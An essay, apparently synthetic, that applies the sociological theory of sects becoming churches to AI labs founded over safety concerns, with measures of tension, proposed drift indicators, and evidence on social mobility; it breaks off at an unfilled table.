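# Sect-to-church drift as a model for AI labs founded over safety

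## The sect-to-church theory and the labs it is applied to

Sect-to-church theory is a body of work in the sociology of religion about how breakaway religious groups change after they succeed. A sect is a religious group in high tension with the society around it, usually founded by people who left a parent body to restore something they thought it had abandoned. A church is a religious body that accepts the society around it and is accepted by it. Both are technical terms, and "sect" is not an insult here. Since the 1920s, sociologists have argued that sects that grow and prosper tend to drop their distinctive demands and accept the society they once condemned.

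Several companies that build AI models began like sects. Their founders thought other developers were careless about the dangers of AI, and gave this as a main reason for starting a new company. The chief examples of these safety-founded labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Does a lab that breaks away over safety become like the labs it left? If so, are the causes the same ones that sociologists found in religion?

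### From two types to one variable

The German sociologist Max Weber was the first to use "church" and "sect" as sociological concepts. He distinguished them by how people normally join, which is by birth for a church and by decision for a sect. William Swatos explains in "Church-Sect Theory," an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, that Weber meant these as ideal types, simplified constructs that work rather like a unit of measurement. Researchers could use them to compare two organizations on a specific point, and no real group had to match either type exactly.

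Ernst Troeltsch, a theologian and sometime associate of Weber, kept the terms "sect" and "church" but distinguished them by the sect's refusal to compromise with the world. According to the reference article *Sects and Cults*, Troeltsch's church addresses everybody, baptizes infants, and tries to dominate society with its values, and as a result society partly comes to dominate it. His sect is a small voluntary society of strict believers who live apart in some way and object both to the world and to the church for accommodating it.

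Swatos thinks this change had a drawback. Observers can check fairly directly whether people join a group by birth or by decision, but what counts as a compromise depends on who is judging. The same difficulty arises with AI companies. When a lab that promised caution releases a powerful model, its critics may think it has given in, while its staff believe they are following the original plan.

Weber's and Troeltsch's types don't explain how a group changes from one into the other. The American theologian H. Richard Niebuhr offered an explanation in *The Social Sources of Denominationalism* (1929), which treated church and sect as two ends of a line and religious history as the movement of groups along it. In rough outline, he argued that an established church compromises with the world, and some of its members, often poor ones, leave in protest. Their new sect demands austerity and discipline,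 which tend to make its members better off. Their children never chose to join as their parents did, so by Weber's test they already belong to something like a church. To keep those children in the faith and survive as an organization, the group relaxes its demands. Niebuhr concluded that a sect in the strict sense cannot outlast its founding generation. Liston Pope's later study (1942) suggested that much of the accommodation often happens while the founders are still alive.

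In the United States, a sect usually ends up as a denomination. Rhys Williams, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *American Religion*, describes denominations as large, reasonably open organizations that coexist with others of their kind and do not claim to hold the only valid version of the truth. This openness then provokes the next schism, in which some members leave to found a rival body, and the cycle starts again. Some sects, such as the Amish and the Jehovah's Witnesses, have instead kept their distance from society long after their founders died. Sociologists call these groups established sects.

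After Niebuhr, sociologists added more types. Howard Becker proposed four in 1932 and J. Milton Yinger six in 1946, and others later subdivided the sect. In 1963 the sociologist Benton Johnson reduced the scheme to a single variable, how far a group accepts or rejects its social environment. "Church" means complete acceptance and "sect" complete rejection, and real groups fall somewhere in between. William Bainbridge and Rodney Stark, who later developed ways to score this variable, wrote in *Sectarian Tension* (1980) that Johnson had freed the theory from the "immobilizing grip" of the older typologies. But Johnson himself noted in *Church and Sect Revisited* (1971) that sociologists still disagreed about how to define the distinction, although most thought the definition should include a group's attitude to its surroundings.

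Johnson's version makes a comparison with AI companies possible because any organization can accept or reject the norms around it, whereas a software company has no counterpart to infant baptism. Bainbridge and Stark call this variable tension, meaning how far a group's norms and practices differ from those of its surroundings, together with the separation and mutual hostility that follow. Drift is a fall in tension caused by the group moving toward its surroundings, not by the surroundings moving toward the group.

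### Methodism as an example of the full path

Methodism went through nearly every stage Niebuhr described. Kevin Corn recounts its history in *Methodism*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society. In the 1730s John Wesley, an Anglican priest, and his brother Charles gathered a group of pious students and instructors at Oxford. "Methodist" was a jeer at their methodical devotions. After a conversion experience in 1738, John Wesley set out to push the Church of England out of its comfortable position in society and take its message to the poor. He recruited lay preachers from among the people he wanted to reach, sent them out on circuits, and organized converts into small classes for prayer, song and mutual criticism. Corn describes the Methodists as living consciously at odds with the prevailing values of all social classes.

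Wesley wanted to reform the Church of England from within. The American Methodists separated largely because much of the Anglican clergy, on whom they depended for the sacraments, fled the colonies during the Revolutionary War. Wesley then authorized an independent church, which the preachers set up at a conference in Baltimore on Christmas Eve, 1784. By 1830 it was the largest denomination in the country. Its preachers had often reached the frontier long before the educated clergy of the older denominations. As the frontier grew richer, the church became identified with a rising middle class, and its worship became more stately and restrained. By the end of the century, its publications showed more sympathy for factory managers than for their workers.

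In the 1840s a Holiness movement arose inside the church to bring back intense personal religious experience, and many of the bishops supported it at first. Some of its leaders eventually gave up on the church and founded their own denominations, including the Pilgrim Holiness Church in 1897 and the Church of the Nazarene in 1908.

Methodism fits the theory less neatly than textbook versions suggest. More than a century passed between Wesley's conversion and the middle-class church of the 1850s, much longer than the single generation Niebuhr allowed. It is also unclear whether drift harmed the Methodists. The sociologists Roger Finke and Rodney Stark date Methodism's decline from the 1850s and blame accommodation, but other scholars reply that Methodist numbers kept growing relative to other Protestant denominations until the second half of the twentieth century.

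The sociologist David Martin raised a more basic objection in 1962. According to First Things' *Denominations and Sects*, he held that the Methodists were never a sect, and that a denomination is a third type of body rather than a late stage of a sect. Martin has a good case by Troeltsch's definition, since Wesley remained a priest of the national church. The objection matters less under Johnson's definition, because the example only has to show that tension fell as the group moved closer to the society around it, and among American Methodists it clearly did.

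### Three labs, two schisms

OpenAI's founders announced it on December 11, 2015, as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) warned that human-level AI could badly damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and said the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI named no rival, but the obvious contrast was with companies such as Google, which had bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) singled out one founder, Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning expert who came from Google. Although OpenAI began as a protest against other developers, it was not a schism, because no faction left Google to start it and its founders had no parent body whose lost purpose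 they could claim to restore.

Anthropic was formed by a schism in the strict sense. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), which tracks researchers' moves between AI organizations, calls the event a "schism" and attributes all the departures to disagreement over OpenAI's approach to safety.

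That account is probably too simple. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes an early quarrel between Dario Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman over whether the company might one day sell human-level AI to governments. A later dispute was over control of the language-model projects, and Amodei also felt that he was denied recognition and left out of important meetings. Mixed motives don't rule out the comparison, because religious schisms have them too. The Methodists who seceded in 1830 objected to having bishops at all, and even the Methodist split over slavery in 1845 was formally a dispute about how the bishops related to the church's governing conference.

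Safe Superintelligence also came out of OpenAI. Sutskever left in May 2024, after the failed attempt to remove Altman as chief executive the previous November, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Hetzner (2024) reported in *Fortune* that Sutskever announced the new company a month later with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. The evidence about motive is thinner here than for Anthropic. The encyclopedia article *Safe Superintelligence* reports that Sutskever thought OpenAI was neglecting safety in favor of commercial opportunities, but also that concerns about communication and trust were the background to his vote against Altman. Whatever the motive, two of the three founders left a parent organization to start a rival whose name states its purpose.

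### What corresponds to what

Applying the theory to these companies means finding a counterpart for each of its terms.

| In a religious body | In an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Member | Employee |
| Parent body | Former employer |
| Second generation | Staff hired after the founding period |
| Surroundings | The AI industry, investors and the state |

The parent body is the part of the theory that fits best, at least for Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI was an odd parent body, though, because it was only about five years old when the Amodeis left and had itself begun as a protest. The nearest Methodist parallel is therefore the Holiness churches, which left Methodism, itself originally a reform movement.

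The comparison is looser when employees are treated as members. Everyone at a lab chose to join and draws a salary, so Weber's test cannot distinguish one lab from another. A lab's "second generation" can only be the people it hires later, who resemble newcomers to a prosperous congregation more than the children of converts. Employees can also change organizations without giving up their convictions. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Because Anthropic already existed, his move was more like changing congregations than a schism. *Pathways to AGI* treats it as part of a wider flow of safety researchers to Anthropic.

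The theory fits labs least well in how it treats a group's surroundings. Sociologists usually measure a sect against a whole society, whereas a lab deals with competitors, investors and governments that want different things from it. It can move toward one of them while moving away from another, so anyone who claims that a lab has drifted has to specify toward whom. There is good reason to count the market among the surroundings. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican presentation of a papal encyclical that every frontier lab (a company building the most capable models), including Anthropic, operates under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. The first pressure he named was staying commercially viable.

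The theory also allows for different forms of protest. *Sects and Cults* distinguishes sects that actively oppose the world from sects that withdraw from it. Safe Superintelligence announced that it would have "one goal and one product" and would "scale in peace", which sounds like withdrawal. Anthropic sells its models in the same market as the companies it criticizes. Some groups protest without leaving. Monastic orders kept their own strict rules but stayed inside the church and relied on it for recruits, and a safety team inside a large AI company is in a comparable position.

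### Comparing organizations without calling a belief religious

People in and around the AI industry often use religious language. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that Altman has compared starting a tech company to starting a religion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *What is Anthropic?* includes an exchange in which an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" called Anthropic a monastery that worships its model, Claude. Anthropic staff disagreed, and one replied that monasteries do not have a department for catching their god in a lie. They were arguing about how a company regards its product, while sect-to-church theory deals with how an organization's relation to its surroundings changes over time.

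The comparison also does not imply that concern about AI risk is a kind of faith. The historian Thomas Moynihan addresses that charge in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, written after the turmoil at OpenAI, when commentators were describing a "religious schism" between people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down. Moynihan finds old theological patterns in the debate. Worries about a superintelligence that nobody can constrain, for instance, resemble late medieval worries about an all-powerful God. But he rejects the inference that the risks are therefore imaginary, since an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Sociologists of religion can likewise describe how the Methodists drifted without judging whether Wesley was right about salvation, and a lab could drift even if its founders were entirely right about the danger.

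No one appears to have worked out the comparison between sects and safety-founded labs in detail, though several writers have come close. *Hot take*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic and other groups that left OpenAI "safety sects". It does not use the sociological theory, and it warns of the opposite of drift, in which groups that insist on purity have too little money and computing power to matter. It predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance. That has not happened, and the last funding round before Anthropic filed to go public valued it at $965 billion. In *AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism*, the essayist ashioyajotham describes a think tank turning into a lab and then into a priesthood, with Anthropic as the main example. The concern there is that belief in extreme risk becomes a claim to authority over everyone else, which is a different process from a group relaxing its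 demands. *EA is too New & Important to Schism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on early Christianity and the Sunni-Shia split, but it is about the effective altruism movement, not companies.

The strongest competing explanation relies on ordinary organizational dynamics. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three past technological disasters to argue that AI companies can complete all their safety processes and still drift toward failure, without negligence or malice. If these dynamics account for everything a lab does, sect-to-church theory adds little beyond vocabulary. The theory's distinctive claims are that success itself weakens a group's demands on its members, and that a group that relaxes them tends to lose its strictest members to a new breakaway group.

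## How tension is measured and how often it falls

Testing both claims requires measuring how much tension a group is in and whether it is falling. It also helps to know the base rate, the share of all sects that eventually make peace with the society around them. Sociologists have done better at defining tension than at counting how often it falls.

### The components of tension

Stark and Bainbridge broke tension into three components: difference, separation and antagonism. The sociologist Ronald Lawson, in *Sectarian Groups and Social Issues* (2001), used this definition to compare four American groups, including the Seventh-day Adventists, who grew out of a movement that expected Christ to return in 1844.

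The early Adventists were different because they kept Saturday as the Sabbath when almost everyone worked a six-day week, and because they gave up meat, coffee, tea and alcohol. They were separate because many of them lived and worked in neighborhoods formed around the church's schools and sanitariums. The antagonism was mutual. Adventists called other Protestant churches "the whore of Babylon", and evangelicals called Adventism a cult.

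These components can change independently. Jehovah's Witnesses were already refusing to salute the American flag when the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that schools could compel children to salute it. Lawson recounts that a wave of violence against Witnesses followed, so antagonism rose although their practice had not changed. Later, two evangelical leaders examined Adventist doctrines and declared Adventists fellow Christians, and relations improved even though Adventists still kept Saturday as their Sabbath.

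Difference is the most useful component for studying AI labs. Separation is low from the start, since researchers move between competing labs. Antagonism is hard to interpret because companies that sell similar products have reason to attack each other even if they agree about safety.

### Pope's checklist

Before Stark and Bainbridge, Liston Pope had tried to measure the same change with a list of signs. Pope was a minister and sociologist who studied the churches of Gaston County, North Carolina. As Silverman, in *Pope, Liston*, explains, this was a textile district where a communist-led union had called a strike at a cotton mill in 1929, and Pope wanted to know how the churches had reacted. Pope, in *Millhands and Preachers* (1942), listed 21 signs that a sect is becoming a church. They include these:

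- Members who own property replace members who own none.
- The group stops ridiculing the established churches and starts to cooperate with them.
- It stops expelling unworthy members and accepts anyone who fits in socially.
- Full-time professional ministers take over from part-time preachers.
- A feeling of persecution gives way to a feeling of success and dominance.
- Members become as concerned with raising children in the faith as with converting adults.
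- Worship becomes restrained, and slow, stately hymns replace ones that sound like folk songs.

Pope then scored the local denominations for 1880 and 1939. In 1880 the Methodists were nearer the sect end on ten of the 21 signs, but by 1939 only two of those ten remained, an emphasis on personal religion and a suspicion of rival sects. The Baptists were sectarian on all 21 in 1880. By 1939 they were still sectarian on eight and close to the church end on seven, and Pope found their position on the other six confused.

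The Baptist result is a good argument for keeping the signs separate. A single score would have put the Baptists somewhere in the middle and hidden that they had changed a lot in some ways and hardly at all in others. By 1939 they had more money and better-trained ministers, but most of their churches still held weekly prayer meetings and yearly revivals, and in 1938 they excluded 118 of their 12,712 members.

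Pope's list has two weaknesses that a list for AI labs should avoid. He drew it up after observing churches like the ones he later scored, so it was likely to fit them. More seriously, its first two signs are the wealth of the members and the wealth of the church. Niebuhr argued that growing wealth causes a sect to accommodate. If wealth also counts as evidence of accommodation, a sect that gets rich and changes nothing else will appear to confirm his theory. A measure of drift in AI labs should therefore leave out valuation, revenue and headcount, which belong among the possible causes.

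### Tension as a formula

Counting signs treats every sign as equally important. It also doesn't show who moved. A simple formula can deal with both problems, at least for the component of difference. For each practice, score the group and its surroundings on the same scale, take the distance between the two scores, and multiply it by a weight for how much the practice matters. Tension is the sum:

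T = w₁|g₁ − s₁| + w₂|g₂ − s₂| + … + wₙ|gₙ − sₙ|

Here g is the group's position on a practice, s is the position of its surroundings, and w is the weight. The vertical bars make the distance positive whichever side scores higher.

In this invented example, the only practice measured is testing AI models for dangerous abilities before release. It has a weight of 1, and a score of 10 means the most thorough testing imaginable. A new lab starts at 9 while the rest of the industry is at 2, so tension is 7. Some years later the lab is at 7 and the industry is at 5, so tension is 2. Two points of the five-point fall come from the lab's own move from 9 to 7, and only those two are drift. The other three come from the industry's move from 2 to 5.

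The gap alone shows that the lab had become nearly the same as its competitors, but not that most of the change happened at the competitors. Many people who found a lab over safety want other developers to become more careful too, so they would see a smaller gap as partly a success. A lab could even reach zero tension without relaxing its practices if every other developer adopted them.

Religious groups have also had their surroundings move closer to them. Lawson notes that the five-day working week, which arrived in the 1930s, removed most of the trouble Adventists had faced over keeping Saturday free, though they observed the Sabbath as before. The formula can show that a group's surroundings moved but not why, so it can't establish that the group deserves credit. A lab that claims to have raised the industry's standards still needs evidence that other companies copied it and weren't responding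 to, say, a new law.

The gap can also stay the same while a lab becomes less careful. Suppose the lab goes from 9 to 7, as before, while the industry goes from 4 to 2. Tension is 5 at both dates, so by the definition used here there has been no drift, even though the lab has given up two points of what it originally demanded of itself. Such a lab can still truthfully say that it is the most careful developer. It is therefore better to report both positions than only the distance between them.

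Choosing the weights is harder than calculating the result, and people who agree on every fact about a lab can still disagree about whether its tension has fallen if they choose different weights. For example, a lab's gap with the industry on testing might fall from 7 to 2 while its gap on openness to outside examiners grows from 3 to 6. If testing has a weight of 0.75 and openness 0.25, tension falls from 6 to 3. If the weights are swapped, it rises from 4 to 5.

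Sociologists have had much the same disagreement about the Adventists. Lawson argues that American Adventism now resembles the mainline Protestant denominations in important ways. He points out that its institutions sought accreditation for their colleges, accepted government money and trained medical orderlies for the army. The Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson knew about the church's hospitals, colleges and stock market investments, but he gave more weight to doctrine and daily life, and called Adventists "a sect that would be, yet cannot be, a denomination." They still keep a different Sabbath and diet, and their teaching about Christ's work in a heavenly sanctuary makes them unacceptable to the fundamentalists who would otherwise be their natural allies.

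A group's measured tension also depends on what counts as its surroundings. Christianity Today's obituary of Stark (2022) recalls that critics of his historical work asked whether Southern Baptists were really in more tension with the segregated South than the more liberal Episcopalians were. Nationally, the Baptists might look stricter and more sectarian, but on race, in the states where most of them lived, they might have been much closer to the local norm. A lab's score likewise depends on whether its surroundings are taken to be its competitors, its investors or its government.

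### Five indicators for AI labs

Pope's method could be adapted into a scale for safety-founded labs by replacing his signs with new ones. The five indicators below are proposed by analogy, and nobody has validated them. Each is something we might expect a lab founded over safety to do differently from an ordinary AI company, and each is paired with evidence that outsiders can at least partly check.

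| Indicator | What to observe | Movement toward the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to stop development | Written conditions for pausing training or release, and any actual pauses | Later versions make the conditions vaguer or harder to trigger |
| Position relative to the frontier | Gap between the lab's best released model and the best model available that day | A lab that promised not to push the frontier starts to lead it |
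| Access for outside examiners | Days of access before release, which version they test, and whether they can publish freely | Less time, or a right for the lab to approve findings |
| Control by people who are not investors | Share of directors whom they appoint, and whether they can remove the chief executive | Investors gain seats or vetoes |
| Revenue given up | Products withheld, customers refused and launches delayed, as a share of actual revenue | The share shrinks as the company grows |

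To measure a lab's tension, a researcher would have to score the lab and other leading developers on the same indicators at the same dates. Scores for the lab alone would show whether it had changed, but not whether it had become more like the others.

Some of these observables are much better evidence than others. A written promise to stop requires little of a company until the conditions for stopping arise, so an actual delay that lost the company money should count for more than any number of published conditions. Similarly, a power to dismiss the chief executive that directors have never used is weak evidence of their control, because outsiders usually can't tell whether the directors are satisfied with how the company is run or know that the staff and investors would overrule them.

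Revenue given up comes closest to what sociologists mean by a costly demand, but it is the hardest to observe because someone has to estimate what the lab would have earned. Labs also have an incentive to describe withholding a product that would have sold badly as a sacrifice. Refusals of a specific customer or contract are easier to verify than general claims of restraint.

A lab's position relative to the frontier is the indicator most open to dispute. Some people who worry about AI risk think a careful lab should stay behind the leaders to avoid speeding up the race, while others think it has to be among them to have any influence. If the founders took the second view, reaching the frontier is part of their plan and shouldn't count as accommodation. The fairest solution is to score each lab against what it said when it was founded, although two labs with identical models could then get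 different scores.

### How many sects become churches

Stark and Bainbridge also compiled the main body of data on how sects develop. They published an article on American-born sects in 1981 and a chapter on them in *The Future of Religion* (1985). Pitchford, Bader and Stark, in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements* (2001), count this as one of only two substantial comparative data sets in the field; the other covers cults. Both include only American groups, and the compilers could code "only a few, quite gross, features" of each group. Such coarse coding can't support the calculation described above, which attributes part of a fall in tension to the group and part to its surroundings.

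Individual case studies, however good, can't supply the missing rates. Pitchford and colleagues give an example from anthropology. Ethnographers who studied single societies had found religion closely tied to morality in one place and unconnected to it in others. Researchers had to record the same facts for 244 premodern societies that believed in a High God before anyone could say that 58 percent of them did not link religion and morality. Scholars have written plenty of case histories of sects, but many omit even basic facts.

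The scholarly blog post *Networks and Religion* (2018), which draws on Stark and Bainbridge's work, says that sect-to-church transformations are "quite rare" but gives no percentage. Most sects stop growing or die out within a few years, because a group in such high tension with society can't recruit enough people. Pope similarly wrote in 1942 that "infant mortality" was high among new sects. His own counts for Gaston County don't show this, since the newer sect denominations had founded 26 churches there since 1920 and abandoned none. But 21 of those churches were less than ten years old, so most had had little time to fail.

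Sociologists can describe transformation as the normal course of events even if it is rare, because the theory is about a subset of sects. Its central proposition, as Everton (2005) states it in *Social Mobility and Sect Transformation*, is that *successful* sects tend to become churches. Most sects never succeed, so the proposition can be true while the great majority of sects never become churches.

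Another invented example shows how much the measured rate of drift depends on which sects are counted. Suppose 100 sects are started, and 80 collapse within a few years without ever lowering their tension. Of the 20 that survive, ten grow large, and nine of those lower their tension. The other ten stay small, and three of those lower theirs. A historian who studies only the large sects will find that 90 percent drifted. The figure falls to 60 percent for all survivors and 12 percent for all sects ever founded. Applying either of the first two figures to sects in general would be survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole population from the members that lasted long enough to be noticed.

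Lawson found that Adventists, Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and Pentecostals had all lowered their tension since their early decades, but he chose these four groups because they were the fastest growing in world Christianity. Pope based his view of how soon sects change on 34 groups, all less than forty years old, and reported that all 21 of those under ten years old already showed clear symptoms of becoming a church. This result is striking for anyone interested in young AI companies, but Pope's account of early change includes renting a hall and buying a piano, which almost any group does if it lasts.

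Survivorship also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Sect-to-church theory holds that success leads a group to lower its tension. But if the strictest groups die out because they can't recruit, groups that softened early will be overrepresented among the survivors, and success and low tension will be correlated even if success never softened any group. Researchers can separate these explanations by establishing whether success or lower tension came first. Pitchford and colleagues recommend a dated timeline for every group, with a parallel record of its membership. For a lab, this would mean checking whether it relaxed a commitment before or after its commercial breakthrough.

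The right rate to apply to AI labs depends on who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic are already large and successful, so they should be compared with successful sects, among which drift seems common. Someone deciding whether to found or fund a new safety lab should consider all sects, for which the most likely outcome is failure before drift becomes an issue. A low overall rate of drift should therefore give founders little comfort. In the invented example, only eight of the 100 sects both survived and stayed strict.

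### Which sects become denominations

Wilson thought that Niebuhr mistook what happened to some sects in late nineteenth- and early twentieth-century America for a universal process. America was unusual because it had no established church, so a sect could rise to the same standing as every other religious body, and because sect members had good chances of rising socially. In his view, "by no means all sects become denominations", and what happens to a sect depends on its beliefs and the circumstances of its origin.

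To support this, Wilson described five international movements that had kept the main features of a sect: they remained in tension with society, tested people before admitting them, disciplined members and demanded total commitment. Two of them, the Adventists and Jehovah's Witnesses, had large central organizations, while the Exclusive Brethren, the Christadelphians and the Testimony tried to have as little formal organization as possible. Wilson concluded that acquiring a bureaucracy does not by itself turn a sect into a denomination. But he picked these cases because they had stayed sects, so they disprove the claim that every sect drifts without showing how many do. Lawson (2019), in *Sect-State Relations*, agrees that the Witnesses became more intransigent and remained an established sect, but treats the Adventists as an excellent example of drift.

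Wilson also tried to predict which sects would drift. In *Sect or Denomination* (1975), he sorted sects into pure types by how they respond to evil in the world. He warned that real sects may combine several types or move from one to another.

| Type | Response to the world | Wilson's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conversionist | Change people's hearts | Salvation Army, Holiness movements, Pentecostals |
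| Revolutionist | Wait for God to overturn the present order | Jehovah's Witnesses, Christadelphians |
| Introversionist | Withdraw into a pure community | Eighteenth-century Quakers, Exclusive Brethren |
| Manipulationist | Use secret knowledge of divine principles | Christian Science |
| Thaumaturgical | Seek relief through spirits or miracles | Spiritualists |
| Reformist | Correct evils one at a time through conscience | Present-day Quakers |
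| Utopian | Rebuild society on a divine plan | Oneida community |

Wilson thought conversionist sects were the most likely to become denominations. They start out close to ordinary Protestantism, so they keep comparing themselves with the older churches. They are easy to join, and their members care more about being saved than about belonging to a particular group, which makes them tolerant of groups with laxer standards. Their campaigns for converts require a central professional staff, which can lose touch with local congregations and begins to judge success by numbers. The movement also sends out new converts who have learned little of its doctrine to recruit others, so its teaching becomes a little more diluted with each round.

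A revolutionist sect is more likely to turn inward than to become a denomination, especially after a prophecy fails. Its members still expect the end of the world, but they give more attention to their own community's life. Lawson (2019), in *From Sect Towards Denomination*, notes that Wilson had reached his conclusion about conversionist sects as early as 1959, and gives the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal body, as an example of such a sect.

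Applying these types to AI labs takes some guesswork. Anthropic is closer to the conversionist type than the revolutionist, with some reformist traits. It competes with the company its founders left and hopes to change how other developers behave. A lab that expects AI to transform the world might seem revolutionist in its beliefs, but Wilson held that formal doctrine isn't the only evidence of how a sect responds to the world, and the labs don't behave like people waiting for an outside power to act. The Holiness churches, the nearest religious parallel to Anthropic's origin, are conversionist on Wilson's list. Several of his reasons seem to carry over to the labs, particularly that such groups compare themselves with older bodies and prefer success that can be counted.

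Safe Superintelligence looks more introversionist because it plans to work in peace on a single product. If Wilson's reasoning holds outside religion, the company should keep its founding demands longer than Anthropic does, as long as it needs to win few customers and absorb few new employees.

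## How growth and wealth change the membership

A group that takes in many new people can change even if none of its original members change their minds. Niebuhr based his account of drift partly on this and partly on the tendency of members of strict groups to grow richer. According to Everton, sociologists now cite upward mobility, where children get better jobs than their parents had, more often than any other cause of drift.

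### From converts to comfortable members

As a sect's original converts die, their children and grandchildren, who never chose its demands, become the majority. Some of them stay mainly because their family and friends are there.

Members also tend to grow richer. *Mobility (Social)*, James Davidson and Ralph Pyle's entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, cites Benton Johnson's argument that working-class Holiness sects taught people to avoid luxuries and plan ahead, which left them with savings. Not every demanding religion has this effect. The sociologist Gerhard Lenski argued in 1961 that obedience to church authority and large families held Catholics back economically.

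Prosperous members give up more than poor ones to meet a sect's strict demands. A farmhand who avoids outsiders loses little, but a lawyer who does the same loses clients. Prosperous members therefore have a reason to press for rules that their neighbors would find respectable. If they succeed, the group appeals to other prosperous people, who join and press to relax the rules further. Everton describes this loop as continuing until the sect has become a church. Davidson and Pyle explain that symbolic interpretations replace claims to absolute truth during this process. Members who dislike the changes may leave to found a new sect, a step that the sociologist James Montgomery has modelled mathematically.

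This argument is weakened by the fact that prosperous members can leave their group instead of changing it. Davidson and Pyle quote a joke by the sociologist E. Digby Baltzell about the average American, the son of a Baptist or Methodist farmer, who becomes a Presbyterian after succeeding in business and finally an Episcopalian to please his wife. Many researchers have documented this kind of switching, although several others think family and friendships explain much more of it than mobility does. When richer members leave a sect, it loses the people who would have pressed for relaxation, and it may stay as strict as it was. So wealth softens a group only if the members who get rich stay and have some influence.

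### Regression to the mean

For decades sociologists explained the rise of sect members by the way they lived, with its hard work and thrift. In 1985 Stark and Bainbridge proposed an additional cause that would operate even if a sect taught its members nothing useful. It is regression to the mean, the statistical tendency of the children of unusual parents to be less unusual than their parents. The formula is:

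expected child's value = population mean + correlation × (parent's value − population mean)

The correlation measures, here on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely children resemble their parents. Suppose a population averages 100 on some trait that helps people get ahead, a sect's founding members average 80, and the correlation is 0.5. Their children should then average 100 + 0.5 × (80 − 100) = 90. If the same correlation holds for the next generation, the grandchildren should average 95, with the gap halving each generation regardless of what the sect teaches.

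The gap between the founders' descendants and the general population closes in this way only if most people are near the population mean on the trait and the trait varies from one generation to the next. The founders' low position must also come at least partly from traits like ability. If it came entirely from a status fixed at birth, such as race in a segregated society, their children would inherit the same disadvantage.

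The formula works in both directions, so a sect that recruited people far above the average should expect their children to fall back toward it. This matters for AI labs, whose founders were already highly educated and well paid. The original mobility argument, in which the poor become respectable, hardly applies to them. But the formula applies to any trait that varies between people, including commitment to a cause.

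### Everton's test

If sects recruit people from low social positions, their members' children should rise more than other people's children. Everton tested this with data from 1991 to 2000 from the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. He treated conservative Protestants, including Southern Baptists, Pentecostals and members of the Church of the Nazarene, as the sectarian group. His sample was 3,229 white men who still belonged to the broad religious tradition they grew up in.

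Everton sorted the men's jobs and their fathers' jobs into five ranked classes: farming, lower manual, upper manual, lower nonmanual and upper nonmanual. Conservative Protestants had started lower, since about 21 percent of their fathers had been in the top class, compared with 37 percent of the fathers of mainline Protestants.

Five classes for fathers, five for sons and four religious groups made 100 cells, and each man fell into one. Everton then fitted log-linear models, which predict the number of men in each cell. His simplest model accounted for how fathers' and sons' jobs were distributed in each religious group and for sons' tendency to stay in their fathers' class. He then added terms for rising one, two, three or four classes, and finally terms for any difference between conservative Protestants and everyone else in those rises.

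They did differ. The odds ratios for conservative Protestants were 1.99 for a one-step rise, 2.36 for two steps, 2.69 for three and 7.69 for four, the full climb from farming to the top class. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens for each time it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in one group as in the other. The three-step estimate was statistically weaker than the rest.

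The gap in Everton's raw counts is much smaller than the figure of 7.69 suggests. Among farmers' sons, 27.5 percent of conservative Protestants reached the top class, compared with 26.0 percent of Catholics and 22.6 percent of mainline Protestants. The model produces a far larger gap because it adjusts for the distribution of sons' jobs, and fewer conservative Protestant sons held top jobs overall (33 percent, compared with 46 percent of mainline Protestant sons).

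By his counts, about 46 percent of the conservative Protestants had risen above their fathers by at least one class, compared with 38 percent of the other men. But the son of a father in the top class can't rise, and fewer conservative Protestants had such fathers. The advantage disappears when those sons are excluded, with 57 percent of conservative Protestants rising and 60 percent of the other men. This fits the idea that sect members rise because they start low, but it gives no sign that a sectarian upbringing makes people rise faster than others who start below the top.

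Everton's statistical support is also mixed. He compared five models on two measures of how well they fitted the data. The best model on one measure was a simpler one in which mobility did not differ between religious groups.

The larger limitation is that Everton measured mobility, not tension. He did not test whether the men who rose wanted a less demanding church, or whether their churches became less demanding. He cites other researchers who found conservative Protestants accommodating to the wider culture on abortion, gender roles and civil rights, but his data don't connect those changes to the men who got better jobs. He also excluded everyone who had switched tradition, as the people in Baltzell's joke do.

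There is reasonable evidence that members of sects rise in status, but much weaker evidence that rising makes them want a laxer group. Park and Reimer, in *Revisiting the Social Sources of American Christianity 1972–1998* (2002), analyzed 38,116 respondents to the same survey. They found that evangelical Protestants had gained about 2.2 years of schooling over the period, and that the gap between the major Christian traditions had narrowed a little. But they also cite research in which evangelicals and Mormons rose in status and kept their sectarian characteristics. They agree with Stark and Finke that both rich and poor join sects, and that the privileged are not underrepresented among the most committed members.

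### Hiring in place of birth

Park and Reimer also attribute about 1.4 of the 2.2 years gained in schooling to younger evangelicals replacing older ones, and most of the rest to individuals who continued their education. Researchers could similarly survey a lab's staff at two dates to estimate how much of a change in its culture came from people changing their views and how much from new people arriving with different ones.

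AI labs add people much faster than families do. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) gives 2023 headcounts for Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a figure for 2026 from the S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public.

| Lab and period | Staff at start | Staff at end | Share of final staff hired during the period |
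|---|---|---|---|
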